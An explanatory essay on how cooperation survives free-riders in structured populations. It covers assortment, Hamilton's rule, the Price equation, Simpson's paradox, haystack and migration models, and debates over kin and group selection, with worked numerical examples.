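# Assortment and spatial clustering: how cooperation survives free-riders in structured populations

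## What is assortment, and how much of it does cooperation need?

In evolutionary theory, cooperation is behaviour that helps others but puts the individual performing it at a disadvantage. A bacterium that releases a digestive enzyme feeds its neighbours as well as itself, but it alone spends the energy to make the enzyme. Neighbours that make none, called free-riders, eat just as well and save that energy, so they should leave more offspring and eventually replace the enzyme-makers. Yet cooperation is common in nature, so something must keep free-riders from taking over.

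Most explanations of how cooperation survives free-riders depend on who interacts with whom. If cooperators receive more help than free-riders do, the extra help can make up for what they lose by helping. This difference is called assortment. It can arise when offspring settle near their parents, when groups form and dissolve, and when individuals leave bad neighbours or choose their partners. The English biologist W. D. Hamilton formulated the idea mathematically in the 1960s for help among relatives, and researchers have since looked for assortment in microbes, human volunteers and, recently, groups of AI agents. It can be hard to find out whether a particular population has enough assortment for cooperation to survive, but we can calculate how much it would need using two simple games.

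### Two games that free-riders win

The donation game has two players. A cooperator (C) bears a cost c to give its partner a benefit b, where b is larger than c. A free-rider (D, for "defector") gives nothing and bears no cost. Two cooperators get b − c each, and two free-riders get 0. When a cooperator meets a free-rider, the cooperator gets −c and the free-rider gets b. A player saves c by not cooperating, whatever its partner does, which makes this the simplest version of the prisoner's dilemma.

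The public goods game extends the problem to a group of N. Each cooperator gives up c to add b to a pool, which all N members share equally, whether or not they contributed. With k cooperators in the group, each member receives kb/N, and a cooperator nets kb/N − c. For example, if b = 3, c = 1 and three members of a group of five cooperate, the pool holds 9 and each member receives 1.8. The free-riders keep all of their share, while the cooperators net 0.8. Yet each member of a group of five cooperators nets 2, while members of a group of five free-riders get nothing.

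In an evolutionary model these payoffs represent reproductive success, so the type with the higher average payoff becomes more common in the next generation. Suppose a fraction p of the population cooperates and the population is well mixed, meaning that everyone draws partners at random. Both types then meet a cooperator with probability p, so in the donation game cooperators average pb − c and free-riders average pb. Cooperators therefore average c less than free-riders, whatever the value of p.

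A type *invades* when it starts out rare and spreads. A common type is *evolutionarily stable* when no rare alternative can invade it. In the well-mixed donation game, a lone cooperator among free-riders earns −c while they earn 0, so it cannot invade and free-riding is evolutionarily stable. A lone free-rider among cooperators earns b while they earn b − c, so it can invade and cooperation is not evolutionarily stable.

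### Help from oneself and help from others

In *A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism*, Fletcher and Doebeli (2009) look for what would reverse the result by splitting each payoff in the public goods game into two parts. One part comes from the individual's own act, and the other comes from what they call the interaction environment, which is the behaviour of everyone else in the group.

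Within a single group, the split shows why a cooperator does worse than a free-rider. The cooperator's own contribution returns b/N to it at a cost of c, and the other k − 1 cooperators give it (k − 1)b/N. A free-rider contributes nothing and receives kb/N from the k cooperators. The cooperator receives b/N less from others because it is not one of its own neighbours. Its own contribution returns that b/N, so its payoff is lower than the free-rider's by c.

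Across a whole population, though, cooperators and free-riders may sit in different kinds of group. Let e_C be the average number of cooperators among the N − 1 partners of a cooperator, and e_D the average number among the partners of a free-rider. Cooperators become more common when

e_C·b/N + b/N − c > e_D·b/N,

and multiplying through by N/b gives

e_C − e_D > cN/b − 1.

The left side is the average number of cooperators around a cooperator minus the average number around a free-rider. The right side is the minimum difference that cooperation needs. With N = 5, b = 3 and c = 1, that minimum is 5/3 − 1, or about 0.67, so cooperators must have, on average, at least 0.67 more cooperators around them than free-riders have.

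The table works this out for four ways of dividing a population into groups of five.

| Grouping | e_C | e_D | Gap | Cooperator's average payoff | Free-rider's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect sorting: groups all of one type | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| Half the groups have four cooperators, half have one | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| Random grouping, half the population cooperating | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
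| One cooperator in every group | 0 | 1 | −1 | −0.40 | 0.60 |

Under perfect sorting, cooperators gain whenever b is larger than c, because N − 1 then always exceeds cN/b − 1. The second row is closer to what one might find in nature. Every group is mixed, and free-riders get a payoff 1 higher than the cooperators in their group. But most cooperators live in groups with many cooperators and most free-riders in groups with few, which is just enough to give cooperators the higher average payoff.

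In the last row, cooperators are spread evenly across groups, which is the reverse of sorting. Each cooperator then has one fewer cooperator around it than a free-rider has, and this gap of −1 is below the threshold of cN/b − 1 at any positive cost. The gap is also −1 whenever all groups have the same composition, such as two cooperators and three free-riders. Random grouping does better because some groups end up with more cooperators than others by chance, and in a large population this variation raises the gap to exactly zero.

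The inequality gives the direction of change over one generation. It doesn't show whether the gap will persist into the next, when cooperators may be more or less common and the groups may have changed. It also relies on the assumption that payoffs translate directly into offspring, which fails when the neighbours a cooperator helps later compete with its own young.

### Hamilton's rule

In the donation game all of a player's benefit comes from its partner, so the condition is shorter. Write P(C|C) for the chance that a cooperator's partner cooperates, and P(C|D) for the chance that a free-rider's partner does. Cooperators gain when b·P(C|C) − c is larger than b·P(C|D), which is to say when

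rb > c, where r = P(C|C) − P(C|D).

This r measures assortment. Suppose one individual in five cooperates, and cooperators make up 60% of cooperators' partners but only 10% of free-riders' partners. Then r is the difference, 0.5, and cooperation spreads if b is more than twice c. If r is the same at every frequency, so is the cooperators' advantage, rb − c, and cooperation can either both invade and resist invasion or do neither. This need not hold in real populations, where assortment often changes as cooperators become more common.

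The public goods game fits the same formula. A cooperator gives its partners a total of (N − 1)b/N, at a net cost of c − b/N after subtracting its own share. In the five-player example, these amounts are 2.4 and 0.4, so r must exceed one-sixth. Here r is e_C − e_D divided by the number of partners, N − 1.

Biologists call rb > c Hamilton's rule. In Hamilton's first version, r stood for relatedness by descent, which is one-half for full siblings, so a gene for helping a sibling should spread if the sibling gains more than twice what the helper loses. The meaning of r then widened in steps, which Fletcher and Zwick (2006) trace in *Unifying the Theories of Inclusive Fitness and Reciprocal Altruism*. In 1970, after contact with the theorist George Price, Hamilton redefined r as genetic similarity between those who interact, whatever its source.

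That version is a regression coefficient. Let p be an individual's score, 1 if it cooperates and 0 if it does not, and let q be its partner's score. Then r = Cov(p,q)/Var(p), the slope of the line that best predicts q from p. With only two types, the line passes through the average partner score for free-riders at p = 0 and for cooperators at p = 1. Its slope is therefore the cooperators' average minus the free-riders' average, which is again P(C|C) − P(C|D).

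van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton’s rule*, derives the rule from this definition in a few lines. Let an individual's fitness be a constant, minus cp, plus bq, plus noise. Price's equation states that when offspring have the same type as their parents, the change in the frequency of cooperators, multiplied by average fitness, equals the covariance between fitness and p. Putting the fitness formula into that covariance gives −c·Var(p) + b·Cov(p,q), or (rb − c)·Var(p). A variance is never negative, so cooperators increase exactly when rb is larger than c.

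In 1985, the biologist David Queller defined r using the partner's behaviour instead of the partner's genes. His r is the covariance between an individual's genotype and its partners' behaviour, divided by the covariance between that genotype and the individual's own behaviour. Fletcher and Zwick apply it to tit for tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and from then on copies the partner's last move. Their population contains only tit for tat and unconditional free-riders, and pairs form at random, so the genetic r is zero.

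The behavioural r depends on how common the cooperative strategy is. Over ten rounds with b = 4 and c = 1, a tit-for-tat player receives help ten times from another of its kind, while a free-rider gets help from a tit-for-tat player only once. Counting a baseline of 1 per round, two tit-for-tat players earn 40 each and two free-riders earn 10 each. In a mixed pair, the tit-for-tat player earns 9 and the free-rider earns 14. With these payoffs, tit for tat spreads if it makes up more than one in 27 of the population and declines if it makes up less. At exactly that share, Queller's r equals c/b, which is one-quarter. So in this population, each strategy is stable against invasion by the other when it is common.

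### Counting oneself: weak and strong altruism

Fletcher and Doebeli also rewrite their inequality as a Hamilton's rule, but with a different r. Since a cooperator in the public goods game draws on its own contribution, they count it among those who help it:

r with self counted = (e_C + 1)/N − e_D/N.

With this r the rule is again rb > c, where b and c are now the full contribution and the full cost. For the four groupings in the table, r is 1, 0.2, 0 and −0.25 excluding the individual itself, and 1, 0.36, 0.2 and 0 including it. Random grouping gives an r of 0 excluding the individual and 1/N including it.

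Either count works if the costs and benefits match it, but a mismatch gives wrong answers. For example, using the self-counted 0.2 for random groups of five in the version with net costs gives a benefit of 0.2 × 2.4 = 0.48 against a cost of 0.4. By this calculation cooperation should spread, but it actually declines.

The 1/N also underlies an old disagreement about what counts as altruism. The biologist David Sloan Wilson called a trait strongly altruistic if it leaves the actor worse off in absolute terms, and weakly altruistic if the actor gains but its group-mates gain more. In the public goods game, contributing is strongly altruistic if b/N is less than c and weakly altruistic if b/N is greater. A trait that benefits only others is always strongly altruistic, as *Genetic hitchhiking can promote the initial spread of strong altruism* notes, while one whose benefit the whole group shares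 can be either.

If b rises from 3 to 6 in the group of five, cooperation becomes weakly altruistic, because each contribution of 1 returns 1.2 to the contributor. The required gap drops to −0.17, so random grouping, which has a gap of zero, is enough for cooperation. This is why a number of biologists have refused to count weak altruism as altruism, and see it instead as self-interest that benefits others as a side effect.

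Fletcher and Doebeli reply that the distinction predicts the outcome only when groups form at random. If every group contains one of these weak altruists, it earns 0.2 while the free-riders around it earn 1.2, so cooperation declines even though each cooperator profits from its own act. With enough sorting, strong altruism spreads. The arithmetic supports them on this point. The actor's return from its own act determines how large a gap cooperation needs (which may be negative), but whether that gap exists depends on the population. *Sensitivity-Driven Migration and the Evolution of Cooperation in Multi-Player Games* (2025) models migrating populations and combines the same two factors. In groups of k + 1, its condition for cooperation compares the cost with the sum of b/(k + 1) and a term for the assortment that migration creates.

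### A deeper explanation, or another way of counting?

Fletcher and Doebeli argue that assortment between a genotype and the help it receives underlies both kin selection and group selection, and that altruism can evolve without shared genes or groups. Several biologists, including Stuart West, had argued that strict altruism evolves only by kin selection, through help that reaches copies of the helper's own genes. Others, including Wilson, had held that selection between groups was an equally valid explanation.

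Their main evidence is a thought experiment about bacteria. An enzyme that benefits others can be switched on by allele A at one locus or by allele B at another, and a cell with both alleles dies. That leaves two kinds of cooperator, Ab and aB, and one kind of free-rider, ab. An experimenter pairs every Ab with an aB, and every ab with another ab. All the cooperators meet cooperators, so A and B both spread and the free-riders disappear. But no cooperator ever helps another carrier of its own cooperative allele, so the genetic correlation between partners is negative at each locus.

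They then consider a more extreme case, in which helping is suicidal. If each carrier of A or B bursts with probability q to release its enzyme, its expected payoff is (1 − q)qb, which is the probability that it survives, times the probability that its partner bursts, times the benefit b. Cooperation evolves when this payoff exceeds what two free-riders earn together.

Fletcher and Doebeli admit that the set-up is very artificial, since an experimenter does all the sorting. It shows that genetic similarity isn't logically required, but leaves open how often anything other than kinship does the sorting in nature, which is the question most biologists care about. The framework has a clearer advantage with mutualism between species. The partners share no recent ancestry, but a cooperator still needs more help from the other species than a free-rider gets.

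Inclusive fitness, the rival view, credits the benefits of help to the giver. Hamilton calculated it by taking an individual's offspring, removing the effects of its social environment, and adding its effects on its neighbours' offspring, weighted by relatedness. Fletcher and Doebeli credit the same benefits to the receiver. Either method works if you count each benefit only once. With r = 0.3, b = 2 and c = 1, cooperation fails because the benefit rb is 0.6, which is less than c. Counting the benefit both as help given and as help received raises it to 1.2, which wrongly predicts that cooperation succeeds.

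Lutz Fromhage and colleagues want to replace inclusive fitness with a measure that adds the effects an individual receives to its inclusive fitness. In *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, Wild and West (2026) argue that this "folk" measure does not by itself predict the direction of selection, and that where it appeared to, two errors had cancelled out. They also correct a common reading of Hamilton, saying that one strips out only the part of the social environment that departs from the population average. They don't dispute that an analysis from the receiver's side can reach an equivalent result, and say that it would in one of their examples, on dispersal, as long as gene effects are additive.

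In the 2010 lecture *Theories and Models of the Evolution of Altruism*, Fletcher called inclusive fitness "an accounting method, not a fundamental mechanism". Queller (2011), in *Expanded Social Fitness and Hamilton's Rule for Kin, Kith, and Kind*, agrees that inclusive fitness is an accounting method, but argues that kin selection is a process, which other accounting methods can also describe. That seems right, and it limits what Fletcher and Doebeli can claim. They concede that their own split is one more accounting method and does not specify what produces the assortment. Saying that cooperators got more help covers more cases than saying that they helped their kin, but it explains less about each case.

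Part of the disagreement is over the word altruism. West and colleagues judge an act by its effect on the actor's lifetime reproduction, so if others' responses later make up for what a cooperator lost, they count its act as mutual benefit rather than altruism. Fletcher objects that this makes the same animal, with the same genes, an altruist or not depending on companions it can neither perceive nor control. Under this definition, a tit-for-tat player is an altruist if it is alone among free-riders but not if it is among other tit-for-tat players.

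In *Beyond inclusive fitness?*, the philosopher Alejandro Rosas (2010) defends Fletcher and Doebeli against inclusive-fitness theorists. He argues that their approach implies a new definition of altruism, under which a cooperative behaviour is altruistic whenever it needs positive assortment between altruists to evolve. Rosas counts weak altruism as genuine, but whether it meets this definition depends on how assortment is measured. Weak altruism can spread in random groups, where assortment is positive only if the actor is counted as its own partner.

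Rosas also disagrees with Fletcher and Doebeli about where assortment comes from. In their view, population structure produces the interaction environment, and the altruistic genotype does not generally control that environment. Rosas holds that traits of the individual altruists control it, and that those traits evolve alongside the altruism. Tit for tat fits Rosas's description, but offspring that merely land near their parents fit it less well.

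In the title of their 2010 invited reply to Bijma and Aanen, Fletcher and Doebeli repeated the claim that assortment is "a more fundamental explanation" than inclusive fitness or multi-level selection. Not everyone accepts the compromise that kin selection and group selection are two descriptions of the same thing. In *The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim*, van Veelen (2020) argues that some group selection is not kin selection, and that Hamilton's rule sometimes gets the direction of selection wrong.

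### When the sources of assortment do not add up

Kinship and reciprocity both create assortment, but their contributions can't simply be added together. Van Cleve and Akçay (2012), in *Pathways to social evolution*, show that this is true even in a very simple model. Two individuals play the donation game over many rounds. Each has an inborn preference for cooperating or free-riding, but in each round, with probability ρ, it ignores that preference and copies its partner's last move. Relatedness is the probability r that an individual is paired with its own type by assortment; otherwise it is paired with a random member of the population.

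When a born cooperator meets a born free-rider, copying pulls their behaviour together. The cooperator ends up cooperating in a fraction 1/(1 + ρ) of rounds and the free-rider in a fraction ρ/(1 + ρ). With ρ = 0.5 that means two-thirds and one-third. Averaging over all the pairs, Van Cleve and Akçay find that cooperators increase when

b/c > (1 + rρ)/(r + ρ).

With no copying, this is Hamilton's rule, and with no relatedness, it is the same rule with ρ in place of r. When r and ρ are both 0.5, b must be more than 1.25 times c. Adding r and ρ would give a total assortment of 1 and a threshold of b > c, which is too low because the two sources overlap. A cooperator whose partner is also a born cooperator already receives help in every round, so the partner's readiness to copy adds nothing.

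Van Cleve and Akçay direct this against Fletcher and Doebeli, and it is a reason not to treat all sources of assortment as interchangeable. But the basic condition still holds. Queller's r, calculated from the behaviour in this model, is (r + ρ)/(1 + rρ), which gives the right threshold. An observer can therefore predict the outcome correctly by recording who actually helps whom, but predicting it from separate measurements of relatedness and responsiveness also requires the product term.

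Synergy causes a different problem. We have assumed so far that a cooperator's gift is worth the same to everyone, but in many games it isn't. One example is the best-known prisoner's dilemma, the one in Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Fletcher and Zwick point out that its payoff for mutual cooperation is 1 lower than adding the separate costs and benefits would give. In such games, Queller's rule needs a further term for how often cooperators meet cooperation.

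For pairs, van Veelen writes the longer rule as

r·b + [r + (1 − r)p]·s > c,

where s is the extra benefit to each player when both cooperate and p is the share of cooperators in the population. Take r = 0.25, b = 2, c = 1 and s = 1. Without the synergy cooperation fails, since rb is only 0.5. With it, cooperators lose ground while they are fewer than a third of the population and gain ground once they are more. They cannot invade, but they are evolutionarily stable if they somehow become common. No single r tells one that.

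Defenders of Hamilton's rule can still write every such case as rb > c by defining b and c as regression coefficients and refitting them to each generation. The rule is then always true. Van Veelen objects that this proves little, because the same can be done with a rule that has no social term. If a single coefficient is fitted for the effect of the gene on its carrier, selection favours the gene whenever that coefficient is positive. This rule also always gives the right direction of selection, yet it hides the help between individuals that one wanted to understand. Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, grants that such criticisms undermine the regression version as a tool for prediction but keeps it as a framework for organising research.

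The alternative is to define b and c by what would change if one individual switched from free-riding to cooperating. *Can Hamilton’s rule be violated?* explains that, under this definition, supporters claim the rule only for games in which switching has the same effect whatever the others do. The donation game and the public goods game above both meet that condition.

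## How can cooperators lose inside every group and still gain overall?

Free-riders can earn more than cooperators within every group and still earn less on average across all groups, as in the earlier example where half the groups had four cooperators and half had one. To see how this changes a population over time, take two groups of 100 individuals, one with 80 cooperators and the other with 20. If x is the share of cooperators in a group, a free-rider there leaves 1 + 3x offspring and a cooperator leaves 0.8 + 3x, which is 0.2 fewer in either group.

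| Group | Cooperators before | Cooperators' offspring | Free-riders' offspring | Total offspring | Cooperators after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly cooperators | 80% | 256 | 68 | 324 | 79.0% |
| Mostly free-riders | 20% | 28 | 128 | 156 | 17.9% |
| Both together | 50% | 284 | 196 | 480 | 59.2% |

The cooperators' share falls in both groups but rises overall, from 50% to 59.2%, because the mostly cooperative group, which started with four in five of the cooperators, more than triples in size while the other grows by about half. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds in every part of the data reverses when the parts are combined. Fletcher and Zwick (2000), in *Simpson's Paradox Can Emerge from the N-Player Prisoner's Dilemma*, produced it in simulated populations, and other researchers have since produced it with living bacteria.

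The cooperators' gain doesn't last if the groups become alike. Suppose the 480 offspring mix and then divide into groups that each have 59.2% cooperators. A cooperator now leaves 2.575 offspring and a free-rider 2.775, so the cooperators' share drops to 57.3%. It will keep dropping as long as the groups are all alike. Cooperators gained in the first round only because the groups differed, so something has to make the groups differ again each round for the gain to continue.

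Keeping the two groups apart only delays the loss. If both keep growing by the same rules, with no limit on their size, the overall share of cooperators rises for five generations and peaks at 73.4%. By then 98% of the population descends from the mostly cooperative group, so differences between the groups can do little more to help cooperators, while free-riders keep gaining inside that group. In generation 21 the cooperators' overall share falls below its initial 50%.

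### The Price equation for groups

The Price equation, which gave us Hamilton's rule for individuals, can also separate what happens between groups from what happens inside them. Let p_g be the share of cooperators in a group and W_g the average number of offspring per member. Let p and W be the same quantities for the whole population. Then

W·Δp = Cov(W_g, p_g) + E(W_g·Δp_g),

where Δ means the change over one generation, and the covariance and the average E weight each group by its size. The covariance measures selection between groups, and is positive if groups with more cooperators grow faster. The other term measures selection within groups, and is negative if free-riders gain ground inside them.

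In our example, W_g is 3.24 in one group and 1.56 in the other, each 0.84 from the average of 2.40. Each group's share of cooperators is 0.3 from the average of 0.5, so the covariance is 0.84 × 0.3, or 0.252. Within each group, the change in share multiplied by W_g is −0.032. Adding this to the covariance gives 0.220, and dividing by 2.40 gives a rise of 0.092 in the overall share of cooperators, from 50% to 59.2%.

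We can also get a general condition out of this. Write b for the benefit of 3 and c for the cost of 0.2, and let V be the variance of p_g across groups. Selection between groups then comes to (b − c)V, and selection within groups to −c[p(1 − p) − V]. Adding them gives bV − c·p(1 − p), so cooperators increase when

V / [p(1 − p)] > c/b.

The left side is the fraction of the population's variation that lies between groups, which geneticists write as F_ST. It is zero when all groups have the same proportion of cooperators. Here it is 0.09/0.25, or 0.36, well above the 0.067 that cooperation requires. It also equals the self-counted r from earlier, which is the proportion of cooperators in the average cooperator's group (68%) minus the proportion in the average free-rider's group (32%).

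The equation holds for any way of dividing a population. *The Price Equation* (2015) derives both kin selection and group selection from it and treats them as equivalent.

### The haystack life cycle

In 1964 the biologist John Maynard Smith described a life cycle that creates new differences between groups. He imagined mice that settle in haystacks, breed there for a while, and then scatter and mix before settling again. *The Concurrent Evolution of Cooperation and the Population Structures that Support it* (Powers, Penn and Watson, 2011) uses a general version of this cycle, in which a few founders from a common pool start each group. Their descendants share a public good for several generations. Then everyone leaves at once, the population mixes, and new founders start the next round. Groups that have grown larger send more individuals into the pool, which is how cooperative groups gain.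 Because each group has few founders, chance alone makes some new groups more cooperative than others.

*Group Selection and the Evolution of Altruism* (Cooper and Wallace, 2001) recounts that Maynard Smith's model eliminated mixed groups immediately, so cooperators could survive only through groups with no free-riders. Popular books repeated the point for decades, describing group selection as if it required a tribe made up entirely of altruists.

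David Sloan Wilson's 1975 and 1987 versions dropped this assumption. Cooperators in a mixed group decline gradually, and the group can send out many of them in the meantime, as our group with 80% cooperators did. Cooper and Wallace point out that all-cooperator groups still determine the long-run result in Wilson's models, because individuals sort into groups only once. If mutation or migration brings a free-rider into the best group, that result also fails.

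### Random groups that last one generation

Hamilton studied the shortest possible cycle in 1975. Groups of n form at random, interact once, reproduce and dissolve. A cooperator gives up c and adds b to the combined fitness of its n − 1 companions, with none of it coming back. Fontanari and Santos (2024), in *Solving the prisoner's dilemma trap in Hamilton's model*, give a short derivation for asexual organisms. If everyone has a baseline fitness of 1 and cooperators make up a share q of the pool, their share in the next generation is

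q(1 − c + bq) / [1 + (b − c)q].

Subtracting q gives a change of −c·q(1 − q)/[1 + (b − c)q], which is negative for any benefit and doesn't depend on group size. While cooperators are rare, they lose a fraction c of their share every generation. They decline because random grouping produces a gap of zero, as we found earlier. A gap of zero is still enough for weak altruism to spread, so Hamilton's model rules out only strong altruism.

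Fontanari and Santos found an exception under sexual reproduction. In their model, every offspring has two different parents from the same group and inherits its behaviour from either with equal probability. In a group of two, both members are parents of every offspring, so a free-rider can't contribute more than a cooperator and there is no selection within the group. Rare cooperators multiply by 1 + (b − c)/2 each generation, so they increase whenever the benefit b exceeds the cost c. In larger groups, cooperation becomes the only stable outcome if the cost is small and the benefit large. The exception disappears if individuals can fertilise themselves.

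### What a second generation changes

Fletcher and Zwick (2004), in *Strong altruism can evolve in randomly formed groups*, showed that strong altruism can evolve when random groups stay together for more than one generation. Most biologists had taken Hamilton's result to mean that altruists also need some special way to find each other.

Suppose founders from a pool of half cooperators and half free-riders settle in random pairs. Out of four pairs, we expect one with two cooperators, two mixed, and one with two free-riders. Each individual leaves 2 offspring, minus 1 if it cooperates, plus 4 times the share of its companions that cooperate.

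| | Founders | After one generation | After two generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descendants of the cooperating pair | 2 C | 10 C | 50 C |
| Descendants of the two mixed pairs | 2 C, 2 D | 2 C, 12 D | 2 C, 32 D |
| Descendants of the free-riding pair | 2 D | 4 D | 8 D |
| Cooperators' share | 50% | 42.9% | 56.5% |
| Assortment r | 0 | 0.71 | 0.91 |

Cooperation spreads only if r exceeds c/b, which is one-quarter here. The founders have an r of zero, so cooperators lose ground in the first generation, as Hamilton found. But because the groups grow at different rates, ten of the twelve cooperators are now in groups made up entirely of cooperators. Among the free-riders, even those in mixed groups have only one cooperator among their six groupmates. This raises r to 0.71 although cooperators have become less common, and in the next generation they more than recover their losses. If the population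 had remixed after the first generation, the new founders would have come from a pool with 42.9% cooperators, and r would have returned to zero.

In this example, the overall gain in cooperation comes entirely from the cooperating pair. But Fletcher and Zwick found that strong altruism can still increase if all-altruist groups are prohibited, if altruists start out rare, if some individuals migrate between groups, or if population growth is restricted. They suggest that altruism may therefore evolve more easily, and in simpler organisms, than most biologists had supposed. One can still describe the process in terms of relatedness, since individuals that stay in their group for a generation end up living with their siblings, but it doesn't require any ability to recognise kin or other altruists.

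### Remixing too early and too late

Cooper and Wallace used simulations to test how long groups should stay together for cooperation to last. Cooperating reduced an individual's fitness by the whole baseline amount, so a cooperator with no cooperating companions left no offspring. The overall share of cooperators started at 50% and always fell at first. With favourable settings, it then rose above 50% before free-riders brought it down again. Cooperation can last over repeated cycles only if the population remixes while the share is above its starting point, because earlier the cooperative groups haven't had time to outgrow the others, and later free-riders have taken over too much of the groups that grew.

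A higher benefit-to-cost ratio widens this window, and having more founders narrows it. The table shows the three cases that Cooper and Wallace simulated over many cycles.

| Founders per group | b/c | Window (generations) | Remixing every | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 2 to 15 | 8 generations | Cooperators take over in nearly all runs |
| 8 | 6 | 7 to 10 | 9 generations | Cooperators either take over or die out |
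| 4 | 3 | 5 to 10 | 8 generations | Cooperators cycle between about 65% and 81% |

With eight founders, the outcome depended mainly on whether the first random draw produced a group of only cooperators, which had a probability of about 0.31. That run and the one with five founders had no mutation, so a group that started with only cooperators stayed that way. The run with four founders is more realistic because 1% of individuals changed type each generation, so no group could remain free of free-riders. It is also the run where neither type eliminated the other.

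### Founders and migrants

Having fewer founders per group helps cooperators because chance differences between groups are larger in small samples. If founders are chosen at random, F_ST, the share of variation that lies between groups, starts at one divided by the number of founders, which is half for groups of two and a tenth for groups of ten.

Founder number is often partly under genetic control, and Powers and colleagues asked whether selection would change it in a way that favours cooperation. Suppose one gene makes its carriers start small groups and another makes them start large ones. Cooperators increase more in the small groups, so the small-group gene and the cooperative gene increasingly occur in the same individuals. Those individuals receive more help, and the small-group gene spreads with them. This works only if carriers end up in smaller groups and the difference in size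 is enough to change the level of cooperation that selection favours. If groups of both sizes are too large for any cooperation, the two genes don't become associated and the process can't start.

That obstacle is smaller in the Snowdrift game, where cooperators do better than free-riders when they are rare in their group. Some cooperation then survives even in large groups, and Powers and colleagues found that this lets small groups evolve from a much wider range of starting conditions. *The efficacy of group selection is increased by coexistence dynamics within groups* (2012) likewise finds that selection between groups is effective over a much larger range of group sizes when cooperators and free-riders can coexist within a group.

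Migration mixes groups gradually instead of all at once. In Schonmann, Vicente and Caticha (2012), *Altruism can proliferate through group/kin selection despite high random gene flow*, groups of n compete with one another, and then a random fraction m of all individuals moves. Relatedness within groups settles at about 1/(1 + 2nm), where nm is the number of migrants per group per generation. With one migrant, relatedness is 1/3, so b must be more than 3 times c for cooperation to spread in a public goods game that members play once. With ten migrants, relatedness falls to 1/21 and b must be more than 21 times c. Migrants in this model move at random, but movement that responds to the neighbours an individual meets can itself bring cooperators together.

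Repeating the game makes cooperation far less sensitive to migration. In a model by Schonmann and colleagues, cooperators contribute in the first round and continue only if at least a fraction c/b of the group contributed in the previous round. In most groups, a rare cooperator therefore loses only its first-round contribution. Occasionally, several related cooperators end up together and benefit for the rest of their lives. With b equal to 3c and a thousand rounds, the required relatedness is about 0.07 under their weak-selection formula, which is low enough to allow about six migrants per generation instead of one. Repetition helps only species that perform the same group activity many times and can stop when it goes badly.

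### Is this selection of groups?

The philosopher Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson made Simpson's paradox central to their 1998 book *Unto Others*. They too used groups of 100 with 20% and 80% altruists. Everyone starts with a fitness of 10, and each altruist gives up 1 to produce 5 for the others in its group to share. The proportion of altruists falls to 18.4% and 78.7% within the groups but rises from 50% to 51.6% overall. Sober and Wilson's interpretation is that selection between groups favours altruism while selection within groups favours selfishness.

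Gildenhuys (2003), in *The Evolution of Altruism*, accepts the model but rejects this interpretation. He observes that Sober and Wilson work out the fitness of altruists and non-altruists in each group and add up the offspring, without ever using a value for group fitness. In his view, altruists succeed simply because most of them live among other altruists and receive most of the benefits. He adds that the groups don't reproduce as groups. They dissolve into a common pool, and a successful group leaves no successor that resembles it.

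He also thinks Simpson's paradox is the wrong comparison. The standard example is graduate admissions at Berkeley, where men seemed to have an advantage only because women more often applied to departments that were hard to get into. Being a man did not affect anyone's chances within a department, whereas being an altruist does affect how many offspring an individual leaves. His point about causes is fair, but the numerical reversal is the same in both cases.

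The absence of group fitness from the calculation is a weaker objection. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith (2002), in *Individualist and Multi-level Perspectives on Selection in Structured Populations*, prove that one can translate either description into the other. Suppose a group of n has i altruists, and each altruist leaves α offspring and each non-altruist β. The group's output is iα + (n − i)β, and the altruists' share is iα divided by that output. From the output and the share, one can recover α and β. The group values of 3.24 and 1.56 in our example therefore add no information to the individual fitnesses, so leaving them out of a calculation can't show that groups play no part.

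Sober and Wilson agree that both descriptions give the right numbers, but insist that only the one with groups describes the causes correctly. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith don't try to settle that dispute, and recommend switching between the two descriptions because each makes different facts easy to see. Gildenhuys's point about reproduction is harder to answer for haystack models, whose groups leave no offspring groups. He allows that selection could act on whole populations, favouring those that regularly divide into unequal groups.

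### Do real populations meet the numbers?

Before the mid-1960s, some biologists believed that predators limit their own breeding to avoid exhausting their prey. In his essay *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the idea mathematically "possible but very difficult". He uses the condition we derived above, that c/b must be less than F_ST, and doubts that foxes and rabbits come close to meeting it.

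Yudkowsky cites a simulation in which altruism lowers an individual's fitness by 3% and all-altruist groups are twice as fit as all-selfish ones. Groups have 25 members, and migrants from other groups replace a fifth of those that die. Altruists barely survive alongside selfish individuals. They disappear if the group size doubles to 50 or the fitness loss doubles to 6%, and they disappear or become a small minority if the group benefit is halved. When the fitness loss exceeds 10%, altruists survive only if groups have no more than about five members.

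This is a strong argument against breeding restraint in foxes, but other species live in much smaller and more separate groups. The myxoma virus, released to control Australia's rabbits, became less deadly within weeks. Mosquitoes carry it between rabbits and bite only live ones, so a rabbit infected with slow-breeding strains passes on more virus. Gildenhuys reports that Sober and Wilson count this as selection among randomly formed groups, with each rabbit as one group. *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics*, a 2001 review, describes further evidence in small arthropods in subdivided habitats. They produce more daughters than sons, which makes a group grow faster, although selection inside a single group would push the ratio towards one to one.

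Yudkowsky's best evidence on what selection between groups produces when it works is an experiment by the biologist Michael Wade, who repeatedly selected insect populations for low numbers of adults. The insects began eating eggs and larvae instead of restraining their breeding. So selecting groups can change behaviour a great deal, but a trait that helps a group get selected need not be cooperative.

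### When groups reproduce as groups

In many recent models groups do leave offspring groups, so Gildenhuys's objection about reproduction doesn't apply to them. The mathematician Daniel Cooney has studied a family of these models with a very large number of groups. *Steady-State and Dynamical Behavior of a PDE Model of Multilevel Selection* (Alexiou and Cooney, 2024) describes a version in which free-riders out-reproduce cooperators within each group, but groups also come into conflict two at a time. The odds of winning depend on how many cooperators each group has, and the winner replaces the loser with a copy of itself.

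For the prisoner's dilemma, Alexiou and Cooney prove that free-riders take over completely if competition between groups is too weak compared with competition inside them. Their simulations suggest that cooperation survives when the relative strength of competition between groups is above a threshold. But even extremely strong competition between groups does not seem to raise the average payoff above that of an all-cooperator group. This is surprising in games where a group does best with a few free-riders, since one would expect selection to favour those groups. Cooney's earlier models had the same limit, which he and his colleagues call the "shadow of lower-level selection".

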